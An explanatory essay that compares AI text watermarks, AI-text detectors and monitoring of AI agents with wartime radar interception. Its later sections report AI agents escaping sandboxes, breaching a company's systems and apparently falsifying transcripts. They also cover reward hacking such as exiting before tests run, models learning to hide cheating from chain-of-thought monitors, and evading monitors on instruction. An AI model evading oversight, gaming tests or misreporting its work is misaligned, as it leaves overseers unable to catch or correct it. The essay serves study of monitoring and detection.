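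By November, Anthropic had listed Sonnet 5, one of the two comparison models, as marked. On the same prompts and with no refusals, its variation had risen from 12 points to 47, in a pattern much like Fable's. This is the better evidence because it compares the same model before and after, as Window's first night did with the German defences. It remains unexplained why Haiku 4.5, the other comparison model, was also newly listed but showed no clear change.

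### Who has to mark what

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that it can be detected as AI-generated. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, under an amendment that came into force in July. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

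Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, point out that Article 50(2) makes the duty to watermark depend on technical feasibility, cost, the limits of each type of content and the state of the art. A weak watermark could therefore comply. The impossibility theorem would make a rule requiring a mark that nobody can remove unworkable for free-form text. Delbianco and colleagues propose that providers instead certify how a mark performs before release, issue signed detector reports and recalibrate the detector afterwards.

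A voluntary EU code of practice includes signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark among its methods, according to the law firm PLMJ. Under the code, logs of past output, which suit text best, can supplement these methods but are not enough alone. Nemecek and colleagues count about 190 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The duty to mark output is separate from the duty to tell readers about it. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the EU's disclosure rule for text generally applies only to published text that informs people about matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and takes legal responsibility for it. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in the same week of August, covers images, video and audio but not text. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on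 much AI-generated content, as well as hidden labels in file metadata.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024 and uses other versions of SynthID for images, audio and video. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026), Google's Karen Massin names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading SynthID but doesn't specify which kinds of content each will mark. OpenAI had built its own text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it, partly because people could get around it and partly because it might burden non-native speakers who rely on AI to write.

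Anthropic began marking text from new Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026 (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). By early December, *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 marked models, including older ones. For six of these, the mark may be unreliable if a user changes certain settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, and to some businesses.

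### What independent tests found

Outsiders cannot run the same tests on Gemini or Claude, so Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's public SynthID-Text software on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated answers to 500 questions with and without the watermark, and set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked answers. The detector caught only 39% of unedited watermarked passages at 200 tokens, and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens.

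This is far below the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported at 200 tokens with a stricter threshold. Their watermark was stronger because it changed the model's word probabilities, and their older model probably spread its probability over more possible next words. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer words, which leaves fewer choices that a watermark can influence. If that trend continues, watermarks may weaken as models improve, even if nobody tries to remove them.

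Longer passages also helped less than the simple formula predicts. If every passage carried an equally strong mark, a hit rate of 39% at 200 tokens would imply about 72% at 400. The shortfall suggests that some answers hardly carry a mark at any length. The test used a simple average, and Google's software includes a trained detector that might do better. Gemini and Claude may use different settings, so these figures are a guide to the method but don't measure either product.

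The watermark was even harder to detect in computer code. When the detector compared a marked sample with an unmarked one, it gave the marked sample the higher score only 55% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had so little choice in what to write. The watermark also lowered Llama's correctness on programming tasks by about three percentage points, but had no measurable effect on Gemma's code or on either model's prose.

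Nemecek and colleagues also reviewed earlier tests of watermarks of this general kind. The marks mostly survived light edits and mixing with human text, as long as enough marked words remained. Paraphrasing with a second model weakened them substantially, and translation removed them. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that light editing probably won't remove its mark completely but a full rewrite will. Some advertised removal tools may still not work. One collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it was effective.

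### Forged marks

A false mark can discredit real material. Someone could add an AI watermark to a genuine witness statement and then invite a journalist to check it. They could collect enough of a model's output to learn which words it favours, and Dathathri and colleagues list such stealing and spoofing as open problems. It is easier to ask the model to reword or translate the statement, which adds the mark without requiring knowledge of the key. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers could accidentally mark their own drafts as AI text by using Claude to tidy or translate them. Anthropic replies that correcting only grammar and punctuation may leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected, but it confirms that a translation carries the mark. It therefore describes a detected mark as a sign that Claude may have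 processed the text, not as proof that Claude wrote it.

Making a mark harder to remove can make this kind of abuse easier. If a detector still recognises a text after someone replaces a tenth of its words, it will also recognise the text after someone changes a few words to reverse its meaning, and a claim the provider's model never made will then carry the provider's mark. Nemecek and colleagues mention watermarks that anyone can verify with a public key but only the provider can create. These would stop an outsider from imitating the pattern, but anyone could still give a genuine statement to the provider's own model and ask for a light rewrite.

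## Detectors that rely on unintended traces

Developers put watermarks in text deliberately. When nobody has planted a signal, detectors of AI-made content have to rely on traces the other side leaves by accident, as passive interception does in radio.

### Homing on a bomber's own signals

A listener can usually detect a radar from much farther away than the radar can detect the listener, because the radar's signal has to travel only one way to reach the listener but must travel out and back for the radar to detect an echo. A jammer has the same advantage at long range. Ten kilometres from a radar, the pulse that strikes an aircraft with a radar cross-section of 5 m² is about 250 million times stronger than the echo that gets back.

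Monica, the tail-warning radar in British bombers, emitted a signal that could reveal a bomber's position. A bomber carrying it crashed in German-held territory in February 1943, about a week after Monica entered service. The German company Siemens & Halske then developed Flensburg, a receiver with aerials on a fighter's wings and tail, and night fighters began to carry it early in 1944. Their crews could follow Monica's signal towards a bomber without switching on their own radar, so they emitted no radar signal for the British to detect.

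The Germans used Flensburg against Monica until the British examined the fighter that landed at Woodbridge in July 1944, after which Bomber Command removed Monica. The Germans had needed about a year to get Flensburg into service, and they were able to use it against Monica for about six months.

H2S was harder to give up. Crews needed it to navigate and to find targets through cloud, so Bomber Command restricted its use instead of removing it. By then German fighters had been homing on H2S with the Naxos receiver for about eight months, including the winter of heavy losses. Nobody can say how many of those losses Naxos caused, because the fighters had other ways to find the bombers. Switching H2S on for only a few minutes gave fighters less time to follow the signal, but crews still had to transmit whenever they needed the radar map.

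A jamming aircraft is an even easier target, because a jammer has to transmit a strong signal to work. Some missiles, such as the American AMRAAM, can home on that signal. The missile can hit the aircraft without measuring the distance to it, by steering so that the direction of the signal stays constant as it closes in. Two approaching ships collide for the same reason if the bearing between them doesn't change. Switching the jammer off removes the signal but exposes the aircraft's radar echo. Some aircraft tow a small transmitter on a cable to draw the missile away.

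Interception works as long as the sender doesn't know about it or needs to keep transmitting. Bomber crews could do without Monica once they knew the danger, but crews who relied on H2S or a jammer often had to transmit anyway.

### Traces in images, sound and text

A photograph carries a faint noise pattern from the camera's sensor, which a generated image lacks. Many image generators build a small picture and enlarge it, which can leave a regular pattern too fine to see. Synthetic speech can have unnatural detail at high frequencies. To build a detector, developers collect real and generated examples and train a neural network to tell them apart, usually without specifying which traces to use. Resizing an image or compressing a recording can erase these traces even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

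A text detector has to rely on the choice and arrangement of words, because text has no pixels or background noise. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) trained detectors on scientific abstracts paired with AI versions of them. Both texts in a pair have the same subject, so the detector has to learn differences in wording. The leading commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, also learn from human texts and AI counterparts, but on a much larger scale.

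A zero-shot detector needs no such examples. It uses a language model to measure how probable each word in a text is, given the words before it. Models tend to choose probable words, so the more probable a text's words are, the more likely the detector is to flag it. These detectors are easy to build but less accurate. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of three caught only 70% of fully AI-written reviews.

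Most of the traces in text seem to come from post-training. A base model learns to continue text of every kind, and developers then post-train it to give helpful answers in a polished style that human raters like. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings of essays, stories, news articles, opinion pieces and abstracts. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the continuations by post-trained models and only 9.2% of those by base models. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. These detectors therefore mainly detect the style of an AI assistant, and a language model can write without that style.

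### A limit on the best possible detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved an upper limit on the AUROC of any detector of AI-generated text. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The other quantity, the total variation distance (TV), measures how much AI and human text differ. It is the largest gap, across all possible sets of texts, between the chance that an AI text falls in the set and the chance that a human text does. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical, and 1 if AI and humans could never produce the same text.

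A detector flags some set of texts, so its hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. Averaging the highest possible hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1 gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, only slightly better than guessing. A detector could then catch at most 11% of AI texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

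The theorem doesn't establish how large TV is for real models. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as models improve. They tested this on small networks trained on artificial data and on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Measuring TV for whole texts is impractical, so they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. TV fell as the models grew. But GPT-2 is a base model, trained only to imitate web text, and post-training seems to move a model's writing away from human text.

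Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small difference becomes a large one when there is enough text. If the samples are independent, the number needed to reach an AUROC of *ε* is roughly proportional to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − *ε*)).

Halving TV therefore quadruples the amount of text needed. Suppose the only difference between AI and human writing is a phrase that appears in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones. TV for a single sentence is then 0.1, and a detector that looks for the phrase has an AUROC of 0.55. Among 100 independent sentences, the phrase would appear in about 55 if an AI wrote them and about 45 if a human did, with a standard deviation of about five, and the AUROC would be about 0.92. With 400 sentences, it would exceed 0.99. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector would catch about a third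 of AI texts that are 100 sentences long and about 95% of those that are 400 sentences long.

Sentences in the same essay are not independent, because they share an author and a topic. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent sentences and find that detection then needs more text. A more serious problem is that people write differently. In the example, a person who uses the phrase in 55% of sentences would look exactly like an AI, and a longer sample would make the detector more likely to flag them wrongly. At 400 sentences, it would do so about 95% of the time.

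This assumption affects how to judge a real case. In 2026, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the submissions to one of its tracks, because Pangram had flagged much of their text. The conference also considered what authors had declared about their use of AI. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled about 3% of short human-written reviews as AI after a model had polished them. If passages in a polished paper triggered false alarms independently at that rate, Pangram would almost never flag half of them, but it could do so much more often if the author's style affected every passage.

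### What independent tests found

In recent tests, the best detectors rarely flagged text that people wrote without AI. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran four detectors on 1,992 passages of news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review. Pangram almost never flagged human text or missed AI text. It was the only detector that could keep its false-alarm rate at or below 0.5% without missing much of the AI text.

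Saha and colleagues used 50,156 peer reviews with different amounts of AI involvement. The human reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, so no chatbot could have helped write them, but they were public, and the companies might have trained their detectors on them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* used 642 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, which a Gemini model rewrote to different degrees. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a newer version of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI text should have been rare.

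The table gives Pangram's results in all five tests, including the one by Nakajima and Mizuno.

| Test | Human text flagged | AI text caught | AI-edited human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Almost none | Almost all | — |
| Saha and colleagues | 0% | 98.3% | 3.1% |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | 0% (abstracts from 2013–15) | About 97% | 64% to 80% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 0.02% | 20% to 94%, depending on the model | — |
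| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 0.01% | 71% (text not in English) | — |

The figures for edited text range from 3.1% to 80% largely because the tests used different editing instructions and counting rules. Saha and colleagues told the model to correct grammar and flow while keeping the content, discarded edited texts that were more than a quarter longer than the originals, and counted only those that Pangram labelled "AI", not "mixed". The study of abstracts used an instruction to rewrite the text and improve the prose, and counted any score of at least 0.5.

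Even the low error rate of 3% causes trouble for a policy that allows polishing but bans AI-written reviews. NeurIPS had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If a tenth of them were polished, that rate would produce about 225 false accusations. Light corrections like those grammar software makes triggered fewer false alarms.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's per-essay false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts counted as evidence of AI use. Applicants also submit several essays, each of which could be wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of essays and errors are independent, an applicant with five essays has about a 2.5% chance of at least one false flag.

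Tests of tools that disguise AI text have produced conflicting results. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram withstood the tool they tried, and in the test on peer reviews it still labelled 92.8% of disguised AI reviews as "AI" or "mixed". But a different tool got more than 96% of AI-written or AI-edited abstracts past both Pangram and GPTZero. In that test, people who submitted their own prose after a model had improved it would have been far more likely to be flagged than people who disguised a fully generated text. Each result applies to one version of a tool and one version of a detector, and developers keep updating both.

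### When a new model arrives

Detectors can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dating from June 2023 to August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. Each model reduced an abstract to key points, then wrote a new one from those points. Detectors trained on a model's output typically caught 99.9% of that model's abstracts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

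A screening service usually has to detect a new model's writing before it has any samples of it. To simulate this, Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on earlier models from the same company. In 18 of 20 cases, the detectors still caught more than 85% of the new model's abstracts. But they caught only 26.6% of abstracts by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. These two models' vocabularies differed most from their predecessors'. In general, the more two models' vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other.

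British night-fighter crews had the same problem when the Germans switched to SN-2 radar, which made the crews' Serrate receivers almost useless even though the German fighters were still transmitting. Muse-Glimmer was likewise still leaving traces, and a detector trained on its output caught 97.4% of it. Collecting samples from a new model is also much easier than capturing a radar, since anyone with access to the model can generate thousands.

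But old models remain in use, so a detector can't simply switch to the new traces. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of abstracts by GPT-4. Together, all 23 specialised detectors caught nearly all the AI-written abstracts, but they also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. (If their errors had been independent, they would have flagged about 21%.) A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of those by Muse-Glimmer.

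Pangram seems to have made a similar choice. It flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but missed 6.5% of those by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. That choice is reasonable for a university that fears false accusations more than missed cases, but it makes "no AI detected" weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The company retired the version tested at the end of September 2026, and its successor may do better.

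### Whose writing detectors misjudge

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research which found that detectors more often mistake human writing for AI output when the writer is using a second language. Zero-shot detectors are especially prone to this error because they treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and writers with a limited vocabulary use common, predictable words. The near-perfect results on published abstracts don't show whether newer detectors avoid the error, since journals select and edit what they publish. A fair test would use unedited writing by people with different levels of English.

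The share of machine-generated text that detectors miss also varies with language and subject. The newer version of Pangram missed 29% of machine-generated text in languages other than English, and an openly available detector missed 64% of the same texts. Pangram's older version missed 45.2% of AI-generated abstracts in the health sciences, compared with 26.5% in the social sciences.

A detector can flag some subjects more than others because people in those subjects use AI more. In the study of 642 abstracts, Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts, all tested as published. Many of the recent flags probably reflect real use of AI, because Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in any subject. Abstracts with longer words and academic vocabulary did score higher, but theologians and political scientists presumably wrote in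 that style in the earlier period too. Some of the recent flags could also come from people who have picked up AI phrasing from what they read.

### Whether the traces will last

Monica's signal endangered crews from the same force that could remove it. With AI text, the developer controls the model's style, but the person who wants to hide the model's use is usually a customer. The developer loses little when a detector catches that customer. It also has reasons to keep AI text recognisable, such as being able to filter it out of the data for future models. Developers therefore probably have little reason to remove traces just to defeat detectors.

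Companies have a reason to change a style that readers find tiresome. A company that trains its model to avoid stock phrases would remove some traces, even if it didn't intend to help anyone evade detection. The training might also introduce new traces, as the change in vocabulary with Muse-Glimmer suggests.

As models have improved, their traces have so far changed more than they have disappeared. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, text from newer models was not clearly harder for Pangram to catch than text from older ones, and detectors trained on the newest models' text still worked. A model can write more clearly or reason better without writing more like a typical person. But the test did not include Claude or Gemini, and it gave every model the same plain instructions. A more capable model may better imitate a particular person's style on request, which would reduce the distance in Sadasivan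 and colleagues' theorem.

How much an evader loses by suppressing its traces depends on what it wants. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used records of 20 real campaigns to simulate accounts that spread propaganda on Twitter. Accounts trained to attract attention became easier to detect because they learned the fast, emotional retweeting typical of campaigns that the platform had already removed. A propagandist who stops behaving that way may also lose the audience, while a student who needs only a grade loses much less by giving up the style of an AI assistant.

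## Monitors of AI agents when one party builds both sides

A company that monitors its own AI agents builds both the monitor and the agents. It can inspect, rerun and change the agents, which no air force could do with enemy bombers. It can also accidentally train an agent to evade the monitor.

### What monitors read and how a case reaches a person

A monitor can read an agent's actions, its written reasoning (the chain of thought) and its internal activity. Actions include the commands it runs, the files it changes and the websites it contacts. The internal activity is thousands of numbers that the model computes for every token. A probe is a monitor that reads these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alert if the total passes a threshold. Developers set the weights using labelled examples of good and bad conduct.

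OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how automated monitors refer suspicious agent activity to people. Probes check every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

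An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first suspicion. Whether that is too long depends on how fast the agent works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. An hour's delay would not have mattered then, but it would matter if an agent needed only ten minutes to break in. OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what the agents had done, so it may be too favourable.

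### Inspecting, replaying and retraining

A developer can examine its own model at any time, whereas the British could not examine an SN-2 radar until a German crew landed at the wrong airfield. The developer can also run the model on the same task a hundred times, then a hundred more with one detail changed. Suppose the model cheats in 30 of 100 runs when the instructions don't mention a monitor, and in 10 of 100 when they do. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the developer would have good evidence, which a single transcript could not provide, that the model behaves differently when told about a monitor.

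False alarms also do less harm when the developer can rerun the model, whereas a radar crew could not make a bomber repeat its approach. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the developer can discard a flagged action and have the model try again.

These advantages depend on keeping the model and its records. After the Hugging Face breach, METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Henry, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. METR also found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. A log that the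 agent could not alter would have been stronger evidence.

A developer can also retrain a model to misbehave less, which is better than catching more of its misbehavior. But the training has to reward good conduct itself rather than avoiding the monitor's alarms.

### Why written reasoning is informative

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal misconduct. One is that a long enough calculation has to pass partly through the text the model writes. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and can return to the start only if the model writes a token and then reads it. If a model has 100 layers and each step of a calculation needs at least one, then 1,000 steps that each depend on the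 one before cannot fit into a single pass.

The other reason is that models often write out reasoning from habit, even when they don't need it, and phrases such as "Let's hack" have revealed what they were doing. This habit is the weaker protection because training can remove it.

Even when a model needs to reason in text to complete a task, only some of its reasoning has to appear there. The incriminating part might be missing, or a reader might not understand it. Some harmful actions also need little reasoning. Researchers are testing designs that carry out long reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, which would remove the need for written reasoning altogether.

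*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can work out, from the evidence it sees, what a model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two parts of it, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text includes the steps that led to the answer). *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) adds that monitorability also depends on which model does the reading. It cites tests in which a planted clue was harder to detect when it mainly affected the final answer than when it shaped the steps before it.

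### How a penalty can teach concealment

If a monitor can recognise misconduct, a developer may want to use its verdict in training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), with a model that was learning to solve programming tasks graded by automatic tests. The model had discovered ways to pass without writing a working program, such as making the program exit before the tests ran. GPT-4o, a weaker model, served as the monitor and caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, but only 60% from the actions alone.

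The researchers then reduced the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. A little of this training made the model cheat less. With more training, the model still cheated often but no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning, so the monitor missed most cases. The experiment covered one kind of misconduct in one family of models, but a simple calculation shows why the problem could be more general.

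Suppose honest work succeeds with probability *p*, while cheating always passes the tests and earns 1 point. The monitor flags concealed cheating at a rate *m* and honest work at a rate *f*, and each flag costs *c* points. Honest work then earns *p* − *fc* on average, and concealed cheating earns 1 − *mc*. Honest work pays better only if

*c* > (1 − *p*) / (*m* − *f*).

If honest work succeeds 40% of the time and the monitor flags 5% of concealed cheating and 1% of honest work, the penalty must exceed 15 points to make concealed cheating score worse on average than honest work. If the model learns to conceal its cheating better and the monitor flags only 2% of it, the penalty must exceed 60. Once the monitor flags concealed cheating no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough. For open cheating, which the monitor flags 95% of the time, the penalty only has to exceed about 0.64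 points. A moderate penalty therefore removes open cheating, but concealed cheating still scores higher than honest work.

Bomber crews never had this kind of feedback. To get it, they would have had to fly against real Würzburg radars thousands of times and hear from the German operators after each flight whether they had shown up on the screen.

A developer can create the same pressure without penalising the reasoning directly. Korbak and colleagues note that training a model to give agreeable final answers may also change its reasoning, because much of the same network produces both. If users can see the reasoning, their complaints could push a company to make it look harmless. Repeatedly using a monitor to find and fix faults in training could also favour models whose faults the monitor misses.

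For example, suppose 20% of candidate models misbehave, and a developer discards every candidate that the monitor flags. If the monitor catches 90% of the bad candidates and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, the share of bad candidates falls from 20% to about 2.5%. But the monitor has already missed every bad candidate that remains, so running it again would provide almost no further assurance.

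Such pressure occurs in practice. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August 2026 *Anthropic Risk Report* includes a section on Anthropic exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a possible way to train for readable reasoning without using a monitor's verdict. The method rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its eventual output. This restored much of the evidence lost in models whose reasoning had become compressed or evasive, and it improved the prediction of unsafe behaviour on three safety benchmarks. The benefits have not yet been shown to survive later training and pressure to evade monitors.

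### What the 2026 measurements found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. In September 2026 the company compared Astra, the model it was releasing, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model performed tasks while a monitor answered questions about what the model had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced the model's answer. The monitor saw the model's reasoning, its actions, or both.

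OpenAI scored the monitor with a measure that, in its basic form, multiplies the hit rate by the share of harmless cases the monitor clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor with a 95% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. One with an 86.4% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate gets the same score, but the first would raise ten times as many false alarms. The measure is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show whether people could keep up with the alarms.

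The table also includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor sees only the reasoning | Better | Worse at most lengths |
| Monitor sees only the actions | Worse | Better |
| Monitor sees both | Better | Worse at most lengths |
| Model follows rules about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
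| Model follows such rules (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Hardest mathematics solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The main reason for the decline is that Astra's reasoning is shorter. It often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and is sometimes empty. When Astra writes more, most of the difference disappears. The difference remained in one set of health questions because a planted opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

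The rules in the control tests were harmless, such as using only lowercase letters. OpenAI runs these tests because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, followed the rules only 1.7% of the time.

The last row measures how much a model can do without written reasoning. AISI expresses the difficulty of a problem as a length of time, and Astra's limit was nearly nine times Sol's. If that figure is right, many tasks that once required written reasoning no longer do. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and AISI did not test whether the model could evade a monitor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had already argued that developers need to know what dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning before they rely on monitoring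 that reasoning.

When OpenAI instructed the models to evade monitoring, Astra got past reasoning-only monitors much more often than Sol did. Monitors that also had access to Astra's actions were far better at detecting sabotage, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that deliberately did badly on a test. Astra showed no ability to hide reasoning that a task required. These results don't measure how often Astra would evade monitoring unprompted.

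OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. Astra would also have received half as many flags if it had misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor had caught half as much. Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests, and conspicuous actions have not become harder to detect, so at least part of the improvement is probably real, though the flags alone can't show how much.

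### Separate sensors and shared blind spots

Using several sensors helps only if they fail in different cases. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of misconduct, and an alarm from either one is enough. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.25% of misconduct. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 2.6%, and the second monitor catches only about half of what the first one misses.

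OpenAI's stages work in sequence, so a case must pass every stage to reach a person. If four stages each independently forward 95% of the real misconduct they receive, only about 81% reaches a person. If the stages shared blind spots, fewer cases would be lost, because every stage would miss the same 5%. But a shared misjudgement would also let the same false alarm through every stage.

Monitors often belong to the same family as the models they watch. In the system card's general tests of monitorability, Sol monitored both itself and Astra. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review its risk assessment, and included the review in its *Risk Report* (2026). METR's investigators also seem to have used OpenAI's models to study OpenAI's agents, since Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that they asked OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens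 a minute.

An agent and a monitor with similar training may misjudge the same behaviour. If one faulty grader taught both that a shortcut was acceptable, neither would treat it as misconduct. In some of OpenAI's coding tests, Astra described a way around the rules as ordinary code reorganisation, while Sol more openly called it a workaround. The Sol monitor did worse on Astra's version. But it was not always lenient with its own family, and flagged some of Sol's legitimate solutions because the reasoning mentioned cheats that Sol had tried and then reversed.

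These results can't show whether another company's model would have made fewer mistakes. A better test would be to give the same transcripts to monitors from several developers and count the cases they all miss.

Some sensors have less in common with the agent. An ordinary program can search network records for unexpected web addresses, and the agent's excuses don't affect the result, but the program finds only misconduct that leaves such a trace. People can also notice things that models miss. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using an AI model to search users' responses for signs of unexpected misconduct.

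Probes of internal activity may be the most valuable addition, since they can work even when an agent writes nothing. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat for reward, and that probes can detect the cheating as it happens. Goodfire sells tools for studying models' internal activity, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Henry cites a more cautious judgement from Google DeepMind's specialists, who said in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods. Probes are trained on known examples, so they may miss new kinds of misconduct. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a probe, the internal signal could change, as written reasoning did in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

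### Secrecy about the monitor

A developer can keep a monitor's instructions and thresholds secret. It is harder to hide that monitors exist, because companies describe them publicly and a later model's training data may include those descriptions.

In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it, and sometimes evaded a monitor that saw only its reasoning. An agent may also act on a false belief that it is being watched. According to Henry, METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident looked into altering their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them, although there was no such scorer. Keeping a monitor secret does little to stop evasion by an agent that assumes one is present.

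Developers could benefit more from keeping one monitor in reserve. They would use its verdicts only to check the other monitors, not to train models or choose which one to release. Like a wartime reserve mode, the monitor would lose value with use. Each time a developer changed a model because of its verdict, the next model would be a little more likely to have faults that the monitor could not detect.

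### Fast updating

Monitors are software, so a developer can change one in days, as quickly as North Vietnamese crews changed their radar tactics. In 2026 OpenAI found that a model for long tasks was failing in ways its pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. After the Hugging Face breach in July, it expanded its monitoring to cover all of Astra's tool use by early September.

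A developer can also make the evading side wait, which no air defence could do to enemy bombers. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned training run on hold. If a company never used a new model until its monitor could handle it, the evading side would never be ahead.

This advantage is useful only if the company is willing to wait, and competition discourages waiting. OpenAI released Astra even though it was harder to monitor than Sol, because other tests suggested that it behaved better. The company says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the system card does not give the limit.

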